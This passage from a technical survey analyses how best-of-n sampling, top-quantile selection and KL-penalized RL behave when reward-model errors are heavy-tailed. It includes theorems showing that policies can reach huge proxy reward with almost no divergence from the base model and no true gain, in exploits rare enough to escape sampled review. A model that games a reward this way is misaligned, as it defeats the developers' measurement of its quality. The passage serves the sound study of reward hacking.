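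*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies the results for independent errors by the tails of the true value V and the error. The best combination is a heavy-tailed V with light-tailed error, because the proxy reward stays informative at the very top. With a light-tailed V and heavy-tailed error, selection stops working. If both are heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If both are light-tailed, a case called "benign" in the paper, the correlation between U and V among the selected answers falls to zero, but V keeps rising toward its maximum. Exponential error is an exception, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that V plateaus even though the error is light-tailed.

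Even in the benign case of normal error, checking a reward model only on its top-scored answers can be misleading. As selection gets stricter, the scores of the selected answers lie closer together, so the differences between them become small compared with the remaining uncertainty about V. Someone who measured the correlation between score and V among these answers would find almost none and might conclude that stricter selection is useless, even though it still raises the average V.

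### How quickly the gain disappears

For a bounded V and an error with a Pareto-type tail, a simple formula gives the true gain at a high threshold. Suppose P(X > t) is approximately C × t^(−ν) for large t, and selection keeps the answers that score above s. For an answer with true value v,

w(v) = P(X > s − v)/P(X > s) ≈ (1 − v/s)^(−ν) ≈ 1 + νv/s.

Weighting the base model's answers by this factor gives a mean true value of

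(E[V] + ν E[V²]/s) / (1 + ν E[V]/s) ≈ E[V] + ν (E[V²] − E[V]²)/s,

where E denotes the mean over the base model's answers. The bracket on the right is the variance of V, so

true gain ≈ ν × Var(V)/s.

Gui and colleagues derive a similar formula for answers that score exactly s, with ν + 1 in place of ν. The two formulas agree because 1/U averages about ν/((ν + 1)s) over the answers above a threshold s.

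The fraction kept is approximately q = C × s^(−ν), so the gain shrinks in proportion to q^(1/ν). With ν = 3, keeping one-eighth as many answers halves the gain. With ν = 1.5, the same change cuts the gain to a quarter. With ν = 10, halving the gain requires keeping about 1,000 times fewer answers, so a reward model with fairly mild heavy-tailed errors could look safe over any practical range.

The gain in this formula is always positive. When X and V are independent, top-quantile selection can never reduce mean true value below the base model's, because a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to pass the threshold. If the error depends on V, selection can reduce it.

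The formula holds only far out in the tail. For the whole range, return to the example where V is 0 or 1 with even odds and the error has a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and scale 1. The mean true value of the answers that score above s is

P(X > s − 1) / [P(X > s − 1) + P(X > s)],

and the fraction kept is half the denominator. At s = 1.7, the two probabilities are 0.267 and 0.094. The selection then contains the top 18% of answers, and its mean true value is 0.267/0.361 = 0.74. The table repeats the calculation for other cutoffs and for normal and Laplace errors with the same standard deviation. As before, these are direct calculations and not published figures.

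| Top fraction kept | Student-t error | Laplace error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (base model) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 18% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2.7% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.01% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Under Student-t error, true value peaks when selection keeps the top 18%, then falls as selection gets stricter. The top 2.7% are only slightly better than the top half. At the top 0.1%, where the threshold is 10.76, the formula predicts a gain of 3 × 0.25/10.76 = 0.070, and the exact gain is 0.071. At the peak, the formula predicts 0.44, but the exact gain is 0.24.

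The value-by-rank curve peaks closer to the top of the ranking than the average does. It reaches 0.76 at a score of 2.3, about 10% from the top, and then falls. Between the top 18% and the top 10%, each further cut discards answers that are better than the selection's average, because the selection includes many unreliable answers from the very top.

Heavy-tailed error can give better results than lighter-tailed error when selection is mild. When selection keeps the top 18%, Student-t error gives the best result of the three. With the standard deviation held equal, a distribution with more huge errors must also have more small ones, which help when selection is mild. A reward model could therefore do better than another in a test with mild selection but much worse under strict selection.

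Let ρ be the correlation between proxy reward and true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb that when errors may follow a power law, keeping a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping no less than the top 14%, and safely keeping the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is intended for errors that are small compared with the spread of V, and it is far too cautious when errors are large. In the Student-t example the correlation is only 0.28, so the rule gives a fraction above 100%, which would rule out any selection. Yet keeping the top 18% raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 74%, and even keeping the top 0.01% does slightly better than the base model.

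## How does the true value of best-of-n change as n grows?

Best-of-n gives an answer at rank u a density ratio of n × u^(n−1), so its mean true value is the average of the value-by-rank curve with those weights:

value at n = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to 1.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) treated the winner's rank as the largest of n random ranks, and Gui and colleagues extended the approach.

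As before, only the ranks of the scores matter. As n grows, the weights move toward the top of the ranking: at n = 64, half of the returned answers come from the top 1.1%. In the limit, only the value of Q near u = 1 matters. So when V is bounded and the error is independent of it, best-of-n has the same limits as top-quantile selection: the highest true value under normal error, a plateau under Laplace error and the base model's mean under heavy-tailed error.

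### What one more draw adds

An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner. It then gains or loses whatever Q does between the two ranks. For the change to cross a given rank u, all n earlier draws must be below u and the new one above it, which has probability u^n × (1 − u). Adding up the changes in Q with these weights gives a formula by Gui and colleagues:

value at n + 1 − value at n = ∫ u^n × (1 − u) dQ(u).

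The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of an extra draw depends mostly on whether Q rises or falls near the cutoff for the top 1/(n + 1) of the ranking. In the toy model with answers A to D, Q rises by 1 at ranks 1/4 and 1/2 and falls by 1 at rank 3/4. The second draw adds 0.25 to mean true value, the third adds 0.03 and the fourth subtracts 0.03. Mean true value peaks at 1.28 when n = 3.

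Best-of-n can get worse with more draws only if Q falls somewhere. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that the curve in n never has more turns than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the curve in n also has at most one peak. This is because going from n to n + 1 multiplies the weight at each rank u by u. Ranks above the peak of Q therefore lose less weight than ranks below it, so once the falling part of Q outweighs the rising part, it does so for every larger n.

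So if Q has a single peak, the first n at which another draw doesn't help is the best n overall. Finding that n requires answers whose true value is known. If K such answers to a question are ranked from lowest to highest proxy reward, the j-th has the highest proxy reward in a random subset of n with probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the answers' true values by these probabilities gives an estimate of the true value of best-of-n for every n up to K, without simulating the selection. The rule can fail for an average over questions, because the averaged curve can change direction more than once, for instance if easy questions peak at a small n and hard ones at a large n.

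Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that the curve has at most one turn for any bounded true value. This is too strong, as a small example shows. Suppose answers are correct if they rank between 50% and 90% or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. The accuracy of best-of-n is then

0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n.

The true value rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45 and recovers to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The proof relies on a result about a fixed function but applies it to a function that changes with n. The theorem does hold when Q changes direction at most once.

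The distinction matters for their tuning method, HedgeTune, which treats n as continuous and looks for the point where the slope of the curve is zero:

∫ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0.

If the true value has a single peak, the solution is the best n. In the example above, the equation has solutions near 3 and 45, and the one near 45 is the worst choice of n.

### How fast each kind of error takes effect

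Under a Pareto-type error with tail index ν, answers that score exactly s have a true gain of about (ν + 1) × Var(V)/s, for bounded V independent of the error. The gain of best-of-n is the average of this over the winner's possible scores. Let s_n be the size of error that one draw in n exceeds, which for large n is also roughly the winning score. Gui and colleagues show that

true gain ≈ (ν + 1) × Γ(1 + 1/ν) × Var(V)/s_n.

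The gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, appears because the winning score varies between sets of draws. It makes little difference, since Γ(1 + 1/ν) is between 0.88 and 1 for any ν of at least 1. The gain depends mainly on s_n, which grows roughly as n^(1/ν), so the gain shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν), the same rate as when top-quantile selection keeps the top 1/n.

For the earlier example, where V is 0 or 1 with even odds and the error has a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and scale 1, Gui and colleagues calculated the exact gain and compared it with the formula. The table applies their ratios.

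| n | s_n | Gain from the formula | Exact gain ÷ formula | Exact gain | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.197 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 0.087 | 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 22.2 | 0.040 | 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.54 |

Going from 100 draws to 10,000 costs 100 times as much and loses three-quarters of the gain.

Under Laplace error, best-of-n approaches its plateau geometrically. Answers that score above 1, the highest possible V, have the plateau's mean true value, so best-of-n can differ from the plateau only when all n draws score below 1. If the Laplace error has the same standard deviation as the Student-t error in the table, 36% of the base model's answers score above 1. The difference from the plateau is then at most 0.64^n, or about 0.01 at n = 10, so further draws barely change the true value.

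When the error is normal, extra draws keep raising the mean true value, but the winning score rises very slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that the largest of n standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln n) and approaches that value as n grows. With the same standard deviation as before, raising the winning score from 5 to 6 takes about 6 times as many draws, and raising it from 10 to 11 takes about 26 times as many. In the 0-or-1 example, direct calculation gives a mean true value of about 0.82 at n = 100, 0.87 at n = 1,000 and 0.91 at n = 10,000.

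Best-of-n approaches the maximum even more slowly when V is continuous, because the best answers are only slightly better than the next best. If V is uniform over a range, Gui and colleagues find that best-of-n falls short of the maximum by about σ/√(2 ln n) for large n, where σ is the standard deviation of the error. Halving the shortfall requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 100 draws to 100 million.

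### Where the peak falls

The best n can be surprisingly small when errors follow a Student-t distribution. Gui and colleagues calculated this n exactly for the 0-or-1 example, with error scales of 1 and 3.

| Tail index | Best n | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 22–24 | 26 |

The rough estimate comes from how fast the log-likelihood of an error falls as the error grows. For a Student-t distribution with scale σ, this rate increases until the error reaches σ × √ν and then decreases. If V varies little compared with the error, Q peaks at a score of about σ × √ν, and the best n is about one divided by the fraction of answers that score higher. That fraction doesn't depend on σ, so the tail index largely determines the best n, and σ mainly affects the height of the peak.

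With ν = 3 and scale 1, the mean true value at n = 11 is about 0.73 by direct calculation. At n = 100, the gain is almost a third smaller.

The proxy reward gives no sign of this, because the mean score of the winner never falls as n increases. With a Pareto-type error, it grows roughly as n^(1/ν), provided that ν is above 1 so that the mean is finite. Zhang and colleagues cover Weibull-type tails, where P(X > t) falls roughly as exp(−t^θ). These are heavy-tailed when θ is below 1, though lighter than any Pareto-type tail. The largest of n independent errors then grows as (ln n)^(1/θ). From n = 100 to n = 10,000, the leading terms imply the following increases:

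- about 1.4 times for normal error,
- 4 times for a Weibull-type error with θ = 1/2,
- about 4.6 times for a Pareto-type error with ν = 3.

When V is bounded, nearly all of this growth in proxy reward is error. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see the fastest improvement in the case where true value is falling.

### Right and wrong answers as competing tails

For tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-n as a comparison between the highest-scored right answer and the highest-scored wrong one. Best-of-n succeeds when the right answer scores higher. If the base model is right with probability p, n draws contain about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones.

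If the errors for right and wrong answers follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, best-of-n usually selects the answer with the largest error. That answer is right with probability p, the base model's accuracy.

Best-of-2 improves on the base model exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. For large n, only the upper tails of the score distributions for right and wrong answers matter. Accuracy can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so we can't tell from an early improvement whether accuracy will eventually rise or fall.

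Unlike the additive model, this account lets the two groups have different error distributions. If both are normal, with right answers scoring higher on average but wrong answers more spread out, the wrong answers' maximum catches up at roughly

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

n* is very sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. When the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. The formula is only a leading-order estimate and ignores p.

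Heavy-tailed scores help if they come mainly from right answers. Suppose the scores of right answers have a Pareto-type tail with index 2 and those of wrong answers have one with index 4. The formula by Yano and colleagues then implies that the failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A perfect selector's failure rate shrinks much faster, because it fails only if all n answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^n.

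They also propose a stopping rule that needs no labelled answers. It fits two normal distributions to the scores drawn so far for a question and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the right answers. After at least 32 draws, sampling stops if the lower-mean distribution is more spread out and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of draws so far. The rule can fail if wrong answers score higher on average or if the scores are far from normal. It also can't account for a rare, huge error that hasn't yet appeared in the draws.

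### Why a rare heavy tail stays invisible

The same limitation applies to any test at small n. Suppose one answer in a million has a heavy-tailed error and the rest have normal errors. With n = 1,000, at most 0.1% of questions will have a heavy-tailed error among their sampled answers. If V ranges from 0 to 1, these errors can change the mean true value of best-of-1,000 by at most 0.001. The measured true value would therefore rise steadily with n, even though the rare errors eventually bring it back to the base model's mean at much larger n.

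Gui and colleagues prove a general version. If two value-by-rank curves differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking, the mean true values of best-of-n differ by at most

(range of V) × (1 − (1 − δ)^n).

For small n this is about nδ times the range, and it reaches about 63% of the range when n = 1/δ. An error in the top 1 in 10,000 answers can change the result of best-of-100 by at most 1% of the range, but it can change the result of best-of-10,000 by up to 63%. Halving the frequency of such errors only doubles the n at which they can have the same effect.

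So measuring best-of-n up to some largest n cannot rule out a later fall in true value. For any measured curve and any chosen precision, a small enough change at the very top of the ranking would leave the curve the same to within that precision but still bring true value back to the mean at larger n. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested per question.

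If errors are comparable across questions, plotting their tail, as described earlier, could show defects far too rare to affect the best-of-n curve. With 64 answers to each of 1,000 questions, the plot could show defects that don't noticeably affect the best-of-64 curve, but not ones much rarer than 1 in 64,000.

### A simulation of 162 settings

Gui and colleagues tested the theory on simulated answers, for which the true value V is known exactly. They combined three distributions of V (uniform, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and normal) with nine types of error and six correlations between proxy reward and V, from 0.5 to 0.95. The errors were normal, Laplace, Student-t with 2.5, 3, 4, 6, 10 or 30 degrees of freedom, and a normal error multiplied by V. For each of the 162 settings, they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 answers and measured best-of-n at 18 values of n. They counted a downturn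 only if the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

| Distribution of V | Clear downturn | Plateau or unclear | Best value at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| 0 or 1 | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Normal | 17 | 6 | 31 |

The uniform case was the main test because it meets the theorem's assumptions. All 24 downturns occurred with Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, for which the true value turned down at every correlation. With normal errors, the true value kept improving, and Laplace errors never produced a clear downturn. Student-t errors with 10 degrees of freedom were borderline, and with 30 degrees of freedom the best result was still at n = 512.

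The last two are also heavy-tailed, so the theory implies that they eventually turn down. They hadn't yet because the factor n^(−1/ν) shrinks slowly when ν is large. At n = 512 it is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. The limited range of n is also why there were fewer downturns with normally distributed V. A normal tail is far lighter than a Student-t tail, so the first theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that true value eventually returns to the base model's mean in those settings too.

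A better reward model delayed the fall in true value and made it smaller. With uniform V and 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moved from n = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to n = 32 at 0.95, and the drop by n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of V. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the drop was only 0.02 and the peak came at n = 128, so a developer who stopped testing there would have seen no downturn.

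## What does a KL penalty do when the error is heavy-tailed?

Best-of-n and top-quantile selection use only the rank of a score, but KL-penalized RL also uses its size. A huge error therefore gives the model a stronger incentive than a moderate one, and the KL penalty has to offset that incentive, which it can't do when the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies then have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, but no more true value than the base model.

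### Large rewards for a tiny divergence

Their Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed probability distribution Q with a finite mean. For any target M, however high, and any ε > 0, however small, some distribution P has a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

The proof constructs P. Pick a high threshold t and a constant c, and raise the probability of a score above t to c/t. Every answer above t becomes more likely by the same factor, and every answer below t becomes slightly less likely by the same factor. This has two effects:

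- The mean score rises by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of the answers now score above t.
- The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(U > t)), where P(U > t) is the base model's probability.

A tail is heavy exactly when ln(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t. The KL divergence therefore goes to zero as t increases, while the gain in score stays at c or above.

Suppose the base model's scores have a Pareto distribution with tail index 3, so that P(U > t) = t⁻³ for t above 1. One answer in 10¹⁸ then scores above a million. With c = 100, the new policy returns such an answer once in 10,000 times. To check the cost:

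- The density ratio for these answers is 10⁻⁴/10⁻¹⁸ = 10¹⁴, and its logarithm is 32.2.
- Weighting by 10⁻⁴ gives 0.0032 nats.
- The other answers contribute about −0.0001 nats, so the total is 0.0031 nats.

Scores above a million average 1.5 million under this distribution, so the mean proxy reward, which was 1.5 before the change, rises by 10⁻⁴ × 1.5 million = 150. The table keeps c at 100 and varies the threshold.

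| Threshold t | Base probability above t | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻² | 0.22 | 150 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0031 | 150 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000045 | 150 |

If c grows slowly with t, the reward goes to infinity while the KL divergence still goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, where they raise the probability of a score above t to t^(−0.8) instead of c/t.

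The construction fails for light tails. If the scores have an exponential distribution with mean 1, ln(1/P(U > t)) equals t, so the KL divergence approaches c nats, or about one nat per unit of reward gained. With standard normal scores, the KL divergence is about ct/2 nats, so aiming for higher scores increases the divergence needed for the same gain.

### What happens to true value

In the million-score example, the policy gives the same answers as the base model 9,999 times out of 10,000. If V lies between 0 and 1, its mean can change by at most 0.0001, whatever the high-scoring answers are like. Someone who read a few hundred of the policy's answers would probably notice nothing unusual.

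By Theorem 2, if a quantity has a light-tailed distribution under the base model, a limit on KL divergence also limits how far its mean can rise, and the possible rise goes to zero as the KL divergence does. For V between 0 and 1, the earlier bound for normal-like tails allows the mean to change by at most 0.04 for any policy at 0.0031 nats.

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 from distributions of scores to language models. Although a model picks one token at a time, any distribution over finished answers corresponds to a policy, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text. The policy gives each token the probability that it comes next, given the text so far, in an answer drawn from the desired distribution. Kwa and colleagues reweight whole answers as in Theorem 1 and convert the result into token probabilities in this way, which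 keeps the KL divergence as small as before.

Corollary 1 combines these results. If true value is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose KL divergence from the base model approaches zero and whose mean proxy reward goes to infinity, while their mean true value approaches a level no higher than the base model's. This is catastrophic Goodhart for a KL-penalized objective. Unlike the threshold results for top-quantile selection, the corollary doesn't require the error X and the true value V to be independent.

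The corollary requires V to be light-tailed. If V also has a heavy upper tail, Theorem 1 applies to V, and some policies with almost no KL divergence have very high true value. One can then infer little about a policy's mean true value from its small KL divergence.

### Why a larger coefficient doesn't help

Raising β rules out the moderate exploits but leaves the rarer, more extreme ones. With β = 1,000, the million-score policy gains 150 units of reward and has a penalty of 3.1, so the exploit still increases the penalized reward. With β = 1,000,000, its penalty is about 3,100, far more than the reward it gains. But at that same β, the policy built to reach scores above a billion gains the same 150 units with a penalty of only 4.5.

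So with unbounded heavy-tailed rewards, the objective has no maximum at any β. An identity in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows the same thing from another direction. For any policy P,

(mean of U) − β × KL(P ‖ base model) = β ln Z − β × KL(P ‖ KL-optimal policy),

where Z is the base model's average of exp(U/β). When Z is finite, the first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only for the KL-optimal policy, which is therefore the unique best choice. When U is heavy-tailed, exp(U/β) grows faster than the tail shrinks, so Z is infinite for every β. There is then no KL-optimal policy, and the objective can go as high as we like.

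### Errors with a large but finite limit

A real language model has finitely many possible answers, so its errors have a largest value B, and the KL-optimal policy therefore exists for every β. When B is large, the true value this policy delivers depends on whether the developer fixes the coefficient β or the KL divergence. The results below are direct calculations, not published theorems, and they assume that X is independent of V under the base model.

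**Fixed coefficient.** Because U = V + X, the weight that the KL-optimal policy gives each answer splits into two factors:

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β).

One factor depends only on V and the other only on X. If V and X were independent before the reweighting, they are still independent afterwards, and the distribution of V is the base model's distribution reweighted by exp(V/β). Therefore

mean true value = mean of (V × exp(V/β)) / mean of exp(V/β),

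where both means on the right are over the base model's answers. The error has dropped out completely. If V is 0 or 1 with even odds and β = 1, the mean true value is e/(1 + e) = 0.73, the same as with a perfect reward model, whether the largest error is 1 or a million.

This formula also gives a short proof of Theorem 4, the favourable result in Kwa and colleagues. The theorem assumes that X and V are independent and light-tailed, that V has no finite upper limit and that U has a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, the mean true value of the KL-optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. A smaller β gives more weight in the formula to the highest values of V, so the mean rises toward the upper limit of V, which is infinite here.

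Light tails alone are not enough for Theorem 4, which requires the KL-optimal policy to exist for every β. With Laplace error of scale b, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite when β is at most b, so the objective again has no maximum. As β falls toward b, the formula becomes the one Gui and colleagues derived for the best-of-n plateau, so KL-penalized RL approaches the same plateau. The theorem holds when the tails are lighter than every exponential, as with normal error.

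**Fixed KL limit.** Suppose the developer allows up to K nats of KL divergence and wants the highest mean proxy reward within that limit. Zhang and colleagues give the solution, which is again a KL-optimal policy, with β set so that the KL divergence equals K.

To find that β, take a simple error that is B for a fraction B^(−ν) of the base model's answers and zero for the rest. This keeps the most important part of a Pareto-type tail that stops at B. The derivation has four steps:

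1. Let a be the share of the policy's answers that have the error B. The reweighting multiplies the odds of such an answer by exp(B/β), so a/(1 − a) ≈ B^(−ν) × exp(B/β).
2. Taking logarithms gives B/β ≈ ν ln B + ln(a/(1 − a)).
3. Raising the share from B^(−ν) to a costs roughly a × ν ln B nats, so the budget holds a near K/(ν ln B). This share shrinks so slowly as B grows that the last term in step 2 becomes negligible next to ν ln B. Hence 1/β ≈ ν ln(B)/B.
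4. When 1/β is small, reweighting by exp(V/β) raises the mean of V by about Var(V)/β.

Putting steps 3 and 4 together,

true gain ≈ Var(V) × ν × ln(B)/B.

This goes to zero as B grows. The budget K doesn't appear because it affects only the smaller term in step 2, so a moderately larger budget would hardly help. With a full Pareto-type tail up to B, errors just below the limit also gain probability. They add only about 1/ln B times as much as those at the limit, so the main term doesn't change.

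The table applies both approaches to the example where V is 0 or 1 with even odds, with ν = 3.

| Largest error B | KL at β = 1 (nats) | True gain at β = 1 | β that gives 2 nats | True gain at 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 | 0.23 | 8.1 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 27.7 | 0.23 | 396 | 0.00063 |
| 1,000,000 | 41.6 | 0.23 | 26,000 | 0.0000096 |

With no error, β = 1 would need only 0.11 nats, and a budget of 2 nats would be more than enough to return a correct answer every time.

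### Why the two approaches give opposite impressions

The coefficient β is the amount of proxy reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. At β = 1, improving V is worthwhile as long as it adds more than one unit of reward per nat. Large errors don't change the penalty per nat, but they make the policy diverge much further. The KL divergence rises to 41.6 nats in the last row of the table, nearly all of it from making answers with an error of a million more likely.

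With a fixed budget, nats used to produce large errors can't be used to improve V. In the last row, raising the share of answers with the largest error by one percentage point uses about 0.39 nats and adds 10,000 units of reward, or 26,000 units per nat. Improving V adds at most one unit in total, so almost none of the budget goes to it. About 5% of the policy's answers have the largest error, and the other 95% are nearly indistinguishable from the base model's.

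With the coefficient fixed at β = 1, the true gain of 0.23 depends entirely on the assumption that V and X are independent. Practically every answer the policy gives has the largest possible error, so good and bad answers must be just as common among these extreme cases as everywhere else. The toy model with answers A to D breaks this assumption because only D is overrated, and the true gain falls to zero when D's error is large.

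A fixed coefficient can also give very different policies for similar reward models. With β = 10 and the same simple error, a largest error of 100 affects 2% of the policy's answers and gives a KL divergence of 0.2 nats. A largest error of 200 affects 98% of the answers and gives 15.6 nats. The true gain is 0.025 in both cases. A developer seeing the second result would probably raise β until the KL divergence looked acceptable, in effect setting a budget.

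### Would training find these policies?

Corollary 1 shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training ends up with one, as Kwa and colleagues stress. The policies with tiny KL divergence are one family among many that score highly, and which kind emerges depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow without limit, in which case true value might grow too. The fixed-coefficient calculation supports their view, since the KL divergence of the optimal policy rises roughly as ν ln B as B grows, instead of falling to zero.

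Training also can't reinforce extreme answers until the policy has sampled them. If one answer in 10¹⁸ scores above a million, a run that samples ten million answers from the base model has about a 1 in 10¹¹ chance of producing one. The policy could still reach such answers gradually if answers with fairly large errors resemble answers with larger ones. The growing scores would then appear in the training logs, where a developer could spot them more easily than in a sample of the final model's answers.

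Some training algorithms also limit the effect of a single score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws several answers to a question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16, this rescaled reward can't exceed √15 ≈ 3.9, however large the error. But if one answer has an enormous positive error, the other 15 all get a rescaled reward of about −0.26, so differences in quality among them have almost no effect on training.

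Kwa and colleagues consider a fixed KL target more dangerous, whether it is enforced by a hard limit or by the adjustable β that Ziegler and colleagues used. They argue from a toy model in which a policy can change the true quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits raise the reward but also increase the KL, so the policy has to compensate by exploiting less often or giving up quality. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, giving up quality reduces the reward very little, so the policy does that first. They expect true value to end up near the base model's level, which the fixed-budget formula also gives for large B.

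Kwa and colleagues also describe an objective that applies a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to the mean reward before subtracting the KL penalty. (The paper prints the KL term with a plus sign, but the argument works only with a minus.) Once the mean reward is high enough, raising it further adds almost nothing, so the only way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence. All near-optimal policies then have about the same true value as the base model. If each answer's reward is bounded instead, no single answer can have an enormous score, and Kwa and colleagues say that this does prevent catastrophic Goodhart.

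These results matter only if reward models have heavy-tailed errors, and the two models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed. Even the best token sequence from the search mentioned earlier would raise a policy's mean score by less than 0.03 if the policy returned it 1% of the time.

### Do current training recipes keep the KL penalty?

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to use a KL penalty, and the choice often depends on where the reward comes from. The best-known recipe without the penalty is *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for models that reason at length before they answer. *DAPO* argues that such a model has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty isn't necessary. It also avoids a learned reward model because of the risk of reward hacking. Its main reward is 1 if the final answer to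 a mathematics problem is correct and −1 otherwise, with a bounded penalty for excessive length. The system scored 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for a plain version of GRPO, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the KL penalty.

*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, follows DAPO in dropping the KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), a method for training models to reason with tools, sets β to zero, and so does *Learning When to Think* (2026), on the grounds that the penalty discourages the exploration needed to find new ways of reasoning. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, drops the penalty because a second copy of the model wouldn't fit in memory.

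Some recent methods still use the penalty. DeepSeek kept it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) but varied its strength by domain, finding that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. *iGRPO* (2026) applies it to every token when training models for mathematical reasoning. In small-scale experiments for *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the reward came only at the end of a task. That term measured distance from the model that had generated the latest batch of answers, not from a base model, so it was meant to stabilize training rather than guard against reward error.

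The KL penalty is still the standard approach for training on human preferences, as in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also ties the penalty to learned reward models, and argues that the penalty may be unnecessary when training models to reason more briefly, as the paper does.

The theorems about heavy tails therefore apply mainly where the penalty remains in use with a learned reward. A reward that can only be 1 or −1 has no tail, so an automatic check can accept wrong answers but can't overrate them by an arbitrarily large amount. With such a reward, the KL-optimal policy gives every accepted answer the same density ratio, and as β falls to zero it becomes top-quantile selection, with q equal to the fraction of the base model's answers that pass. If the developer removes the penalty altogether, nothing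 in the objective keeps the accepted answers in the base model's proportions, and the policy may concentrate on a few of them, including ones the check accepts by mistake.

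## Which method keeps the most true value at the same KL divergence?

The best method depends on how heavy the error's tail is. When true value and error are both normally distributed, the KL-optimal policy keeps the most true value at any given KL divergence, and best-of-n keeps almost as much. When the error is heavy-tailed, top-quantile selection and best-of-n can still increase true value substantially at a KL divergence where the KL-optimal policy barely increases it.

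### Normal true value, normal error

If V and X are independent and normal, the mean true value of the answers with a given score is a straight-line function of that score. For any method that chooses answers by score alone,

true gain = (Var(V)/Var(U)) × proxy gain,

where the proxy gain is the rise in mean proxy reward. The KL-optimal policy has the highest mean proxy reward of all policies at its KL divergence, by definition, so here it also has the highest mean true value.

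The table gives the proxy gain of each method in standard deviations of U. In each row, the KL-optimal policy and top-quantile selection have the same KL divergence as best-of-n. The figures in the table, and any below without a named source, are direct calculations, not published results.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | KL-optimal policy | Best-of-n | Top-quantile selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
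| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 2.31 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 3.08 |

The true gain, in standard deviations of V, is the gain in U, in standard deviations of U, times the correlation between U and V. With a correlation of 0.5, the true gains at 1.84 nats are 0.96 for KL-penalized reinforcement learning, 0.88 for best-of-n sampling and 0.76 for top-quantile selection.

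Best-of-n achieves 91% of the KL-optimal policy's gain at n = 4 and 94% at n = 1,000. Top-quantile selection starts at 67% and reaches 90%. It does worst at low KL divergence because it ignores score differences above the cutoff, which are informative when V and X are normal.

### Heavier tails reverse the order

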